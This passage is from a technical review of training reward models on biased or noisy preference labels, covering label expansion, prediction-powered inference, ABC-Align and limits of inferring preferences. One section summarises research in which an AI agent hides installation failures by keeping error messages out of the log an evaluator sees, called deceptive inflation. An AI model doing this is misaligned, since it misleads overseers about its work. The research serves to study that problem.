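LENS, a method from Tao and colleagues, creates additional pairs by altering embeddings instead of writing text or inserting flaws. An embedding is the long list of numbers a language model uses to represent a response internally. LENS trains a variational autoencoder on the embeddings of 1,000 human comparisons. This small network compresses each embedding to 16 numbers and then reconstructs it. Adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers before reconstruction gives a slightly different embedding, as if from a similar response. Each new embedding keeps the original's label, preferred or rejected. A small reward model then trains on the original and new embeddings.

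The labels are therefore inherited from the original comparisons. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions and with high probability,

new margin ≥ original margin − aσ√d − bε,

where σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of compressed dimensions, ε is the reconstruction error, and a and b are constants. With little noise and accurate reconstruction, a clear preference keeps its direction. But the margins in this formula come from the reward function that best fits the annotators' choices, so the guarantee preserves the annotators' ordering, including their biases. In the length example, 1,000 comparisons contain about 350 wrong labels, and expanding them eightfold gives 8,000 comparisons with about 2,800 wrong labels.

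When the original labels are good, the method can produce a better reward model from them. In one test, each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and a separate reward model graded the pick. On Anthropic-HH, expanding the original 1,000 comparisons eightfold raised the grade from 1.43 to 2.20. Generating and labelling new text responses instead raised it from 1.49 to 1.93, and producing the data took 18 times as long. Starting from only 100 comparisons, a fourfold expansion raised the grade from 0.68 to 0.93. The grade also depended on the amount of noise. It was 1.96 with a variance of 0.01, 1.63 with 0.001 and 1.51 with 1.

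The grader was a Skywork reward model, and two of the four models Bharadwaj and colleagues tested are also from the Skywork family. A grader bias towards padding could inflate these results. As a second check, GPT-4 compared language models fine-tuned on the responses each reward model selected, and chose the LENS version 61% of the time.

### Do inserted flaws resemble natural ones?

McAleese and colleagues compared inserted bugs with bugs that contractors had caught during ordinary labelling of ChatGPT's code. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. Part of the difference comes from selection, since somebody had already noticed every natural bug in the set.

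Training on inserted bugs still helped with natural ones. CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. But its advantage over the standard ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. A constructed set can therefore teach a critic to ignore types of flaw that the people who built the set did not think of.

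Wang and colleagues' self-taught evaluator shows a similar gap. Its accuracy rose by 12.9 points on RewardBench, but by only 5.5 points on human-labelled HelpSteer2 comparisons and 1.1 points on MT-Bench, which also uses human judgments. MT-Bench may have left little room for improvement, because the evaluator started at 77.8% and GPT-4 scored only 79.1%. Chi and Wang found weak transfer from logic to mathematics. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, a Llama model's F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 constructed examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. The subject and the source of the errors both changed, so the low scores cannot be attributed to unrealistic errors alone.

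*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* provides the sharpest comparison. The researchers trained small models to notice inserted errors, then tested them on new inserted errors and on mistakes by a twin model trained only on correct solutions. The table shows the share of errors each model recognised.

| Model and task | Inserted errors | The twin's own mistakes |
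|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The inserted multiplication errors were realistic. For 70% of Qwen2.5's mistakes, the program that inserted errors had assigned a probability above 15% to the exact wrong step. The researchers attribute the drop to context, since a model's own mistakes occur in the particular contexts where that model tends to go wrong. Whatever leads a model to make a mistake may also make the mistake look right when the model checks it. A reward model that scores another model's responses might avoid this problem, but perhaps not if both started from the same base model. The researchers didn't train a reward model, so the drop may be smaller for one.

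Editing can leave traces in a response even when the flaw it adds is realistic. In the training pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected response, so a reward model could fit the pairs by penalising GPT-4o's phrasing and ignoring the jargon. The test pairs partly guard against this because both responses are rewrites. However, the versions with the feature came from the same model and instructions as in training, so a reward model that had learned to recognise that style would also pass. Rewriting the chosen training responses too, without adding the feature, would remove much of the trace.

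McAleese and colleagues looked for such traces by training classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small classifiers struggled, which suggests that the alterations left no simple mark. Larger ones did better, possibly by finding the bugs. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they must have relied on more than the cues the classifier used.

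### Varying the rate and mix of flaws

None of these experiments tested the equivalent of error inflation, which would mean making inserted flaws more common while keeping the proportions among them fixed. Wang and colleagues came closest by testing seven mixtures of constructed and human-labelled pairs, ranging from all constructed to all human-labelled. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 83.3% and 85.8% and showed no trend. Two mixtures tied for the best result, one with twice as many human-labelled pairs as constructed ones and the other with five times as many constructed pairs as human-labelled ones. The test varied the share of constructed pairs but kept the kind of flaw the same.

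The source of the pairs had clearer effects. Safety comparisons raised the evaluator's score on safety from 69.2% to 87.0%, and mathematics problems raised its score on reasoning from 78.5% to 83.0%. Only the pairs built from general reasoning questions improved its score on difficult conversations. The safety labels came from people, and the mathematics labels came from checked solutions.

Two projects do set a rate for inserted errors, though they train models to solve problems rather than score responses. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* inserted one to four errors into 20% of the training solutions and kept that share fixed. For multiplication, the researchers tuned the frequencies of the error types to maximise the accuracy of a separate model. For Sudoku, inserting only invalid moves taught no self-correction, so for half of the errors they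 used moves that were allowed but not yet justified. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) includes a parameter α for the share of training examples that begin with a flawed step.

A direct test for reward models could use the rare security holes from the earlier example, which appeared in 2% of comparisons. A developer would raise that share to perhaps 5%, 10% and 20% by inserting holes, then measure how the reward model scores programs with naturally occurring holes. A reward model that cannot reliably identify a hole would probably learn to mark down code that resembles it. Raising the share would then help it catch more holes but also lead it to penalise more safe programs.

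## Combining a few trusted labels with many biased ones

Constructed pairs teach a reward model only about the flaws that somebody thought to insert, whereas a trusted label on an ordinary comparison can expose any error in the cheap label beside it, even one that nobody expected. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, relies on this by measuring the cheap source's error on the few items that also have trusted labels, then using that measurement to correct the result for all the others.

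### Measuring the error and subtracting it

In the length example, the longer response is better in half of all comparisons. A developer who does not know this has cheap labels on 100,000 comparisons, and 75% of them favour the longer response. Experts and the cheap source then both label a random sample of 200 further comparisons. Suppose the cheap labels favour the longer response in 76% of this sample and the expert labels favour it in 52%. The cheap source overstates the share by 24 points, so the corrected estimate for the whole pool is 75 − 24, or 51%.

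Nobody had to work out why the annotators erred or which feature to split a confusion matrix by, because the 24 points include the effect of length and of any other annotator habit that changes the share.

The 200 expert labels alone would give a standard error of 0.035, and the full correction gives 0.038, which is slightly worse. The cheap labels are wrong 35% of the time, and subtracting them adds their noise to the estimate. The usual remedy is to apply only a fraction λ of the adjustment:

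estimate = expert share + λ(cheap share in the large pool − cheap share in the expert sample).

The best λ in this example is 0.4, which lowers the standard error to 0.033, the same precision as 227 expert labels alone. More accurate cheap labels would help more. If they were right 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, combining them with the same 200 expert labels would be as precise as using about 560 expert labels alone.

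### The same correction in a training loss

To train a reward model, the developer replaces the shares with average losses:

loss = L_n + λ(L_N^f − L_n^f).

L_n is the reward model's average loss on the n comparisons that have trusted labels, computed with those labels. L_n^f is its average loss on the same comparisons with the cheap labels, and L_N^f is its average loss on the N other comparisons, also with the cheap labels.

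The term in brackets averages to zero because both parts estimate the reward model's loss against the cheap source, only on different random samples of comparisons. Any bias in the source shifts both parts by the same amount on average, so the expected total is the loss on trusted labels for any λ. In a particular sample, the bracket is rarely exactly zero. It measures how far the trusted comparisons happen to differ from the pool, and the method uses this difference to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

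In the length example, the correction reverses the model's preference when the shorter response is better. Let m be the margin in favour of the longer response, and set λ to 1. In these comparisons, the cheap labels favour the longer response 60% of the time, so the slope of the cheap loss is σ(m) − 0.6, and training on that loss alone would settle at a margin of 0.41. Changing a label from "longer" to "shorter" adds m to the loss. The trusted labels make this change in 60% of these comparisons, which adds 0.6 to the slope and makes it σ(m), the same as with correct labels. This slope is always positive, so training lowers m past zero and the model comes to favour the shorter response.

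Like the loss corrected for flip rates, this loss can fall without limit if the model memorises trusted comparisons on which the trusted and biased labels differ. The trusted comparisons must also be a random sample from the pool, whereas a developer could carry flip rates over to topics without trusted labels.

### Why more cheap labels stop helping

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that this approach has a limit in training. At each step, a training program estimates the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter changes that lower the loss fastest. With the best λ, the variance of the PPI gradient is

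S/n + C²/((N + n)σ_f²), where S = σ² − C²/σ_f².

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient from a single comparison with its trusted label, σ_f² is the same variance with the cheap label, and C is the covariance between the two. S is the part of the variation in the trusted gradients that the cheap ones cannot predict. Adding cheap labels increases N and shrinks the second term but leaves S/n unchanged, so the variance has a floor of order 1/n.

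The same formula applies to the estimate of a share. In the length example, the expert verdicts have a variance of 0.25, the cheap verdicts have a variance of 0.1875, and their covariance is 0.075, so S is 0.22. With 200 expert labels, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.22/200), or 0.033, however many cheap labels are added. S is zero only if the trusted and cheap gradients vary in exact proportion, as they would if the cheap source never erred.

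Frankel and colleagues cite two 2025 papers that found similar limits. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. Mani and colleagues showed that PPI with a tuned λ can do worse than the trusted labels alone when the two sets of labels correlate too weakly for the sample size.

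### Accepting some bias

The floor applies only to gradients that are right on average. ABC-Align gives up that requirement and mixes three gradients with two adjustable weights, a and b:

- The gradient from trusted labels gets a weight of a.
- The gradient from cheap labels on the N other comparisons gets a weight of b.
- The gradient from cheap labels on the trusted comparisons gets the remaining weight, 1 − a − b.

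Setting a to 1 gives PPI, with b in the role of λ. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 means training on cheap labels alone. If the cheap gradient has a bias of size B, the mixture has a bias of (1 − a)B, whatever the value of b. With plenty of cheap labels and the best b, the expected squared error is

(1 − a)²B² + a²S/n,

which is smallest at

a* = B² / (B² + S/n).

The trusted correction gets more weight when the other labels are more biased and when there are more trusted labels to measure that bias. The table shows this for B² = 0.01 and S = 1.

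| Trusted labels, n | a* | Squared error, unbiased (a = 1) | Squared error, cheap labels only | Squared error at a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00091 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000099 |

At n = 100, bias and noise are equally large, and splitting the weight halves the error. At n = 10,000, the bias can be measured so well from the trusted labels that leaving any of it in the estimate reduces the error by only 1%.

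A mixture with a below 1 trains the reward model, on average, as if a fraction a of the labels were trusted and the rest were cheap. Where the shorter response is better, the model learns that annotators choose the longer one with probability 0.6(1 − a). With a = 0.5, this probability is 30%, which gives a margin of 0.85 in favour of the shorter response. The ranking is correct, but the margin is too small. If a is below one sixth, the model still ranks the longer response higher.

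The weights can be this low because n in the formula is the number of trusted comparisons used for a single gradient estimate. In the reward-model experiments, each training step used 16 trusted comparisons and 128 cheap ones. With B² and S as in the table, a* would be 0.14 at every step, however many trusted labels the developer had. Noise partly averages out over thousands of steps but bias does not, so the best weight for one step can be too low for the whole run. An appendix to *ABC-Align* proposes a variant that keeps a running estimate of the bias and subtracts the remaining bias.

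B and S are unknown, so the program has to estimate them as it trains. Squaring a noisy measurement of the bias would overstate the squared bias, because the noise gets squared too. Frankel and colleagues avoid this by splitting the trusted batch in half, measuring the difference between the gradients from trusted and cheap labels on each half, and multiplying the two measurements. The noise in the halves is independent, so it cancels on average. They use these estimates directly in one experiment. In the others, the program adjusts a and b slightly after each step to reduce an estimate of the gradient's error.

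### What the experiments found

The simplest experiment used artificial responses, each described by 20 numbers, with 50 trusted comparisons and 5,000 biased ones based on a distorted version of the true score. When the distortion was small, ABC-Align nearly matched training on the biased labels alone and beat PP-SSL, a 2025 method that keeps a at 1 and tunes λ during training. As the distortion grew, ABC-Align gave more weight to the trusted labels and its accuracy declined gradually. The gains were largest on close comparisons.

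This test favored the cheap labels. Under its stated design, even the strongest distortion would reverse only about 7% of verdicts. The trusted labels also contained some random noise and the cheap ones did not, so without distortion the cheap labels were more accurate.

The experiments with language models added two comparisons: training on trusted labels alone, and pooling all labels without correction. For reward models, the researchers trained only the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the public Skywork collection. They kept 1–10% of the original labels as trusted and turned the rest into cheap labels by flipping 5–20% of them at random. They also trained a whole language model with DPO on about 60,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, with 10% of the cheap labels flipped. The table gives accuracy for some of these settings; PPE is a test built on human votes from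 Chatbot Arena.

| Experiment and test | Trusted share | Trusted only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 20% flipped, held-out Skywork | 1% | 0.64 | – | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Reward model, 10% flipped, RewardBench | 5% | 0.611 | 0.648 | 0.670 | 0.692 |
| Reward model, 10% flipped, PPE | 5% | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.623 | 0.650 |
| DPO, held-out UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
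| DPO, held-out UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Another experiment used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The prompts were school mathematics problems. The trusted score came from checking the final answer, and the other came from a reward model. Accuracy with ABC-Align rose from 0.721 when 5% of prompts had trusted scores to 0.752 when 30% did. PP-SSL was 1.5 to 2 percentage points less accurate.

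ABC-Align is designed to combine biased labels from an AI judge with trusted labels from people, but few of these experiments use that setup. Random flips preserve the order of responses, so a method that relies on flipped labels risks little when the test measures only rankings. The DPO experiment uses no human labels, since even its trusted labels come from GPT-4.

A smaller set of runs used verdicts from actual models instead of flipped labels. Frankel and colleagues say these verdicts disagreed with the trusted labels mostly over wordiness and formatting. In these runs, 5% of the labels were trusted.

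| Source of cheap labels | Agreement with trusted labels | Trusted only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B reward model | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 0.5B reward model | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Untrained scoring layer | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

This is the most relevant evidence for systematic error, and ABC-Align does best in every row. But its five-point gain in the last row is hard to explain, because the labels there come from an untrained scoring layer that agrees with the trusted labels no more often than chance. Such labels should add nothing, and PP-SSL does match training on trusted labels alone. ABC-Align also does better with the Qwen source than with the more accurate Llama source.

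Another result fits poorly with the main table. In a test of fixed weights, with 5% trusted labels and 10% flips, ABC-Align reached about 0.68 on held-out comparisons, well below the 0.77 reported for the harder setting with 1% trusted labels and 20% flips. The same test did support the central idea, since the best fixed mixture with a < 1 scored about 0.69 and the best with a = 1 scored about 0.67. Until someone explains these differences, the derivation of a* is better supported than the size of the gains.

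### Crowdworkers as the biased source

Many developers get their biased labels from crowdworkers rather than an AI judge, and their trusted labels from experts. The formulas still apply, but collecting the labels is harder because the developer has to pay crowdworkers for every verdict, whereas an AI judge can label the trusted comparisons at almost no cost. The simplest plan is to have crowdworkers label the whole pool, then send a random sample of it to experts.

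The proofs in *ABC-Align* also treat the cheap label as fixed for each comparison, but a crowdworker's label depends on who gets the task and when. The bracketed term in the PPI loss still averages to zero if the vendor assigns the trusted comparisons to crowdworkers in the same way as the rest. If the vendor gives that batch to its best workers, the measured error will be too small and the correction will leave some of the bias.

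Variation among workers raises S, because one worker's vote predicts the expert verdict less well than a stable judge's would. Collecting several votes per comparison helps if the developer uses the share of votes as the cheap label. In the length example, a majority verdict treats a 90% vote and a 60% vote for the longer response alike. The share of votes preserves the difference, and the developer can use the trusted labels to learn how each share relates to the expert verdict.

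| Crowd votes per comparison | S | Value of 200 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 227 |
| 5 | 0.15 | about 340 |
| 25 | 0.06 | about 880 |

Real votes would be harder to separate, because a 60% share can also mean that the two responses are nearly equal. Experts also disagree with each other, which raises S further even if their labels can be trusted. One could test the approach on MultiPref by hiding most of the expert verdicts, training a reward model with the rest, and scoring it on the hidden ones.

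Ordinary users are a cheaper source still. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider the votes people cast when a chatbot shows them two responses and asks which is better. They propose drawing the two responses from different models, A and B. If careful judges prefer A with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, chooses A with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

A user who clicks at random picks A half the time, so a rate close to one half suggests inattention. But the votes alone don't determine both the user's attentiveness, η, and the probability that an attentive user picks A, μ. A 60% rate could come from a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 or from a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a very small trusted set of a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts.

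The set of expert labels may be too small to measure attentiveness precisely. With 40 expert labels and a true μ of 0.6, the standard error of μ is about 0.08, nearly as large as the 0.1 difference between μ and one half that the method relies on. An error in μ rescales every user's score but keeps their order, so the developer could still drop the least attentive users. However, the method doesn't detect bias, and neither does a consistency check. If model A flatters more than B and is also better, a user who always votes for the more flattering response will look highly attentive.

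### Using human labels to guide machine labels

Trusted labels can also improve the cheap labels themselves before any training loss uses them. Liu and colleagues did this for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They kept a "gold" set of human-verified comparisons and a larger "silver" set that language models labelled, and ran the following cycle eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the silver set and test it on the gold set.
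2. For each gold comparison that the reward model gets wrong, find up to eight similar comparisons in an unverified pool. For those it gets right, find fewer as its confidence rises.
3. Have several language models label the new comparisons. Each prompt includes similar gold comparisons with their human verdicts as examples.
4. Combine repeated answers from each model, then combine the models, and add the results to the silver set.

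Human verification continued throughout, so the gold set grew as well. The researchers then processed tens of millions of further comparisons without human help. One filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified comparisons. The filter kept an existing label if this model agreed with it and so did either the language models or the best reward model from the earlier cycles.

To check the labelling, Liu and colleagues relabelled the gold set in four ways. The table shows how often the labels from each method matched the original gold labels. "Objective" comparisons, such as those about a fact or whether code works, have an uncontroversial answer. Reasonable people might disagree about "subjective" ones.

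| Who labelled | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Language models with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without language models or other tools | 81% | 76% |

A label counts as "correct" here if it matches the verdict of people who could use search engines and leading language models, though the protocol forbade them to rely entirely on a language model. The table therefore shows that guided machines come closer than unaided people to the verdicts of people with tools, not that they judge better than people. Some of that agreement could come from the language models' influence on the gold labels. The 93% would also be inflated if the search for examples could return the comparison being labelled, along with its gold verdict. For subjective comparisons, agreement mainly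 shows that the machines learned the gold annotators' standard.

Reward models scored higher with human guidance. After eight cycles, a reward model trained on the filtered data averaged 79.0 across benchmarks, and 83.0 when the training data also included the rejected labels, reversed. Without human guidance, the corresponding averages were 74.2 and 74.5. In a separate check of the large-scale filter, people agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed.

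Curation lacks PPI's guarantee because any remaining errors go straight into training. A developer could combine the two by using the curated labels as the less trusted source in PPI. If errors were equally common in both directions and the share being estimated were about one half, 1,000 trusted labels would give as precise an estimate as about 1,330 would alone when combined with a source that is right 75% of the time, or about 3,840 with one that is right 93% of the time. The developer would have to keep some gold comparisons out of the prompts, since measuring the machines' error on labels that helped guide them would underestimate it.

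### Where to spend a small budget

A developer with the budget for only a few trusted labels might collect them where the cheap source is most likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI judge is confident on 80% of the comparisons in a pool and errs on 1% of those, but errs on 30% of the rest. If the developer sampled comparisons at random, most of the trusted labels would only confirm verdicts that were already right. The most efficient plan is to use about 58% of the trusted labels on the comparisons where the judge is uncertain. This gives as precise an estimate of the judge's overall bias as a random sample with nearly twice as many labels.

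The sample is then no longer representative, so the developer must weight each trusted label to correct for the selection. In this example, a label from the confident group gets a weight of about 1.9 and one from the uncertain group about 0.35. Every comparison must also have some chance of being selected. A judge that confidently prefers wordy responses makes its worst errors in the confident group, and a developer who never samples there will not find them. Frankel and colleagues list several extensions of PPI for choosing which items to label, including two from 2026, but their experiments use random samples.

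Liu and colleagues had language models label comparisons similar to those their reward model got wrong. People mostly started with objective, uncontroversial comparisons, because those were quicker to verify and had clearer answers. The study therefore did not test whether human labels are worth more where the cheaper labels are wrong. Near the end of the project, Liu and colleagues came to think it might be better to have language models describe how the two responses differ and to choose comparisons for annotation using those descriptions, but they could not afford to do this for millions of comparisons.

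To test how much care to put into each label, the researchers had the same annotators label three similar subsets under different conditions, then used each subset to improve a reward model that started at 71.0.

| What annotators had | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

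The full protocol gained 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for plain annotation. The subsets contained different comparisons, and earlier reward models trained on them had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the increase from 71.4 to 72.1 may partly reflect this difference in data. The full protocol's gain is too large to be explained this way. Liu and colleagues estimate that each verified label cost between $0.10 and $0.70. For a budget of $50,000, they suggest spending about half on 50,000 human labels and the rest on machine labelling at 1 to 5 cents per comparison.

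## When annotator error cannot be told from preference

Every method for combining trusted and cheap labels starts from a few verdicts that somebody has declared correct. Without such verdicts, or an assumption to replace them, a developer cannot separate annotators' errors from their preferences, however many comparisons they label. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An annotator's choices come from a preference and a choice rule, which turns the preference into choices. The rule includes every habit, misjudgment and lapse of attention.
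2. The developer observes only the choices.
3. For any preference at all, some choice rule would turn it into exactly those choices.
4. The choices alone therefore rule out no preference.

The third premise holds because a choice rule need not depend on the preference and can just list the observed choices. More plausible rules cause the same problem, for example when annotators choose the longer response in every comparison.

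| What they prefer | How they choose | What a good system would write |
|---|---|---|
| Long responses | They pick what they prefer | Long responses |
| Accurate responses | They mistake length for accuracy | Accurate responses |
| Short responses | They pick what they like least | Short responses |
| Nothing in particular | They pick the longer one out of habit | Anything |

All four explanations predict the same choice in every future comparison, so collecting more labels cannot show which is correct. The third looks absurd only because we assume that people try to get what they want. Reward-model training relies on a similar assumption, the Bradley–Terry choice rule, under which people more often pick what they value more. Training on these labels therefore produces a reward model that matches the first explanation.

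### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this does not work for inferring preferences. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

If a program specifies a preference and a choice rule that together explain an annotator's choices, a few more instructions will make it apply the rule to the preference and output those choices. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program that outputs the choices. But a few instructions also turn that shortest program into a complete explanation, such as "annotators want to do exactly what they do, and they do what they want" or "annotators want nothing and make these choices out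 of habit". These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest available.

If we reverse both the preference and the choice rule, the choices stay the same and the program is barely longer, so we cannot even tell a preference from its opposite by picking the simpler program.

A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and an explanation would have to include such details. They present the claim about length as a conjecture and support it with the variety of human judgments about what is rational. The whole argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could contrive a language in which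 the right explanation is the shortest.

People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for the smallest set that would let a program infer the rest from data.

### Learning the bias from data

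In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two such assumptions. They simulated people walking through small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to small rewards nearby, or misjudged the risk of slipping onto a bad square. Each of the six types also had a noisy version.

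Researchers trained a neural network to model how a demonstrator turned rewards into movements, then used it to infer the rewards from the movements. In one version, they trained the network on 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In another, they used no known rewards and started with the network imitating a perfect planner, assuming that the demonstrator was nearly rational. Both versions assumed that the demonstrator planned the same way in every maze.

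The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, averaged over the 12 demonstrators.

| How the network modelled the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Fixed as a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| Fixed as a planner that makes random errors | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
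| Learned with neither aid | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only when the network that learned it was trained on known rewards or started from a rational model of the demonstrator. The network also planned imprecisely. For the perfect demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered only 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results are more favorable to learning, because the exact algorithm averaged only 71.9% over all 12 demonstrators and fell to 8.7% when an otherwise perfect planner made random errors.

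For preference labels, mazes with known rewards correspond to comparisons with trusted labels. Assuming that demonstrators are near-rational corresponds to assuming that annotators are usually right, which is false in the length example wherever the shorter response is better. The demonstrators were also simpler than people because each had one bias that never changed.

A known bias can help us infer what a person prefers. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone who must pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows their preference.

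### What each method assumes

The methods for correcting preference labels all escape the argument by adding something to the choices.

| Method | Assumption that separates error from preference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry training | Annotators favour the better response in every kind of comparison |
| Label corrector or corrected loss | The trusted labels are right, and error rates measured on them apply to other comparisons |
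| Dawid and Skene's confusion matrices | Annotators err independently, and most do better than chance |
| Bias term left out of the score | The developer knows how much of a feature's effect is bias |
| Dropping labels that contradict their neighbours | Most labels on similar responses are right |
| Constructed pairs | The alteration makes the response worse |
| Prediction-powered inference | The trusted labels are right and come from a random sample |

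A developer can use additional trusted labels to check some of these assumptions, such as those about the stability of error rates and the effect of an alteration. Checking the trusted labels themselves requires an even more reliable source.

### When the trusted labels share the error

An expert and a crowdworker may both be unable to see the same flaw. Their labels then agree, so the measured error rate is zero and prediction-powered inference makes no correction.

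Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this case, which they call partial observability. In one example, an AI agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that depends on them. The evaluator sees only a log of the output, and the agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

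Suppose, for illustration, that the evaluator values skipping the installation at 0, a visible failure at −3 and a hidden failure at −4. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, the empty log has an expected value of −0.4. The evaluator therefore prefers the hidden failure to the visible one by 2.6 and, under the Bradley–Terry model, chooses it 93% of the time, although it is actually worse by 1. The evaluator will prefer the hidden failure unless they put the chance that the log hides one above 75%. Adding more evaluators with the same log and the same beliefs would not change this preference.

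Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent looks better by making the evaluator overestimate it more. In the opposite problem, overjustification, the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no message, so a suspicious evaluator assumes the agent skipped it. The agent therefore learns to print long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, any agent that is optimal for such feedback but not for the true preference must show at least one of the two problems.

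A developer who knew exactly what evaluators believed on seeing each log could account for those beliefs in the training loss. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary training failed in all four, but training that used the evaluator's beliefs found the best action in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine which action was best.

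Knowing the evaluator's beliefs is not always enough to infer the reward. For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. A reward function could score suppression very highly and its absence correspondingly low, and still match every choice. When the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred reward.

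Real evaluators do not have beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models such beliefs mathematically.

### Beliefs about what the system can do

Labels can also depend on how capable the annotator thinks the system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. An annotator who overrates the car will recommend the cliff road, even if their preferences about speed and safety are right.

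To test whether such beliefs influence people's choices, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

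A vote for the cautious drive can therefore mean that someone values safety highly or that they distrust the car. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about the system's known limitations, or regularly showing them its current behaviour. In a simulation where the agent sometimes moved at random, they varied how much randomness the annotator expected. The correct expectation gave the best results at three of the four levels of randomness. At the fourth, where the agent moved at random 10% of the time, expecting no randomness gave better results.

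### Strong models trained on weak labels

If nobody can supply trusted labels, a capable language model might still know the right answers from its earlier training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of human annotators. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They then measured

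share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the supervisor is the small model, the student is the large one, and the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 62% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, which suggests that it was learning the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at peak accuracy recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

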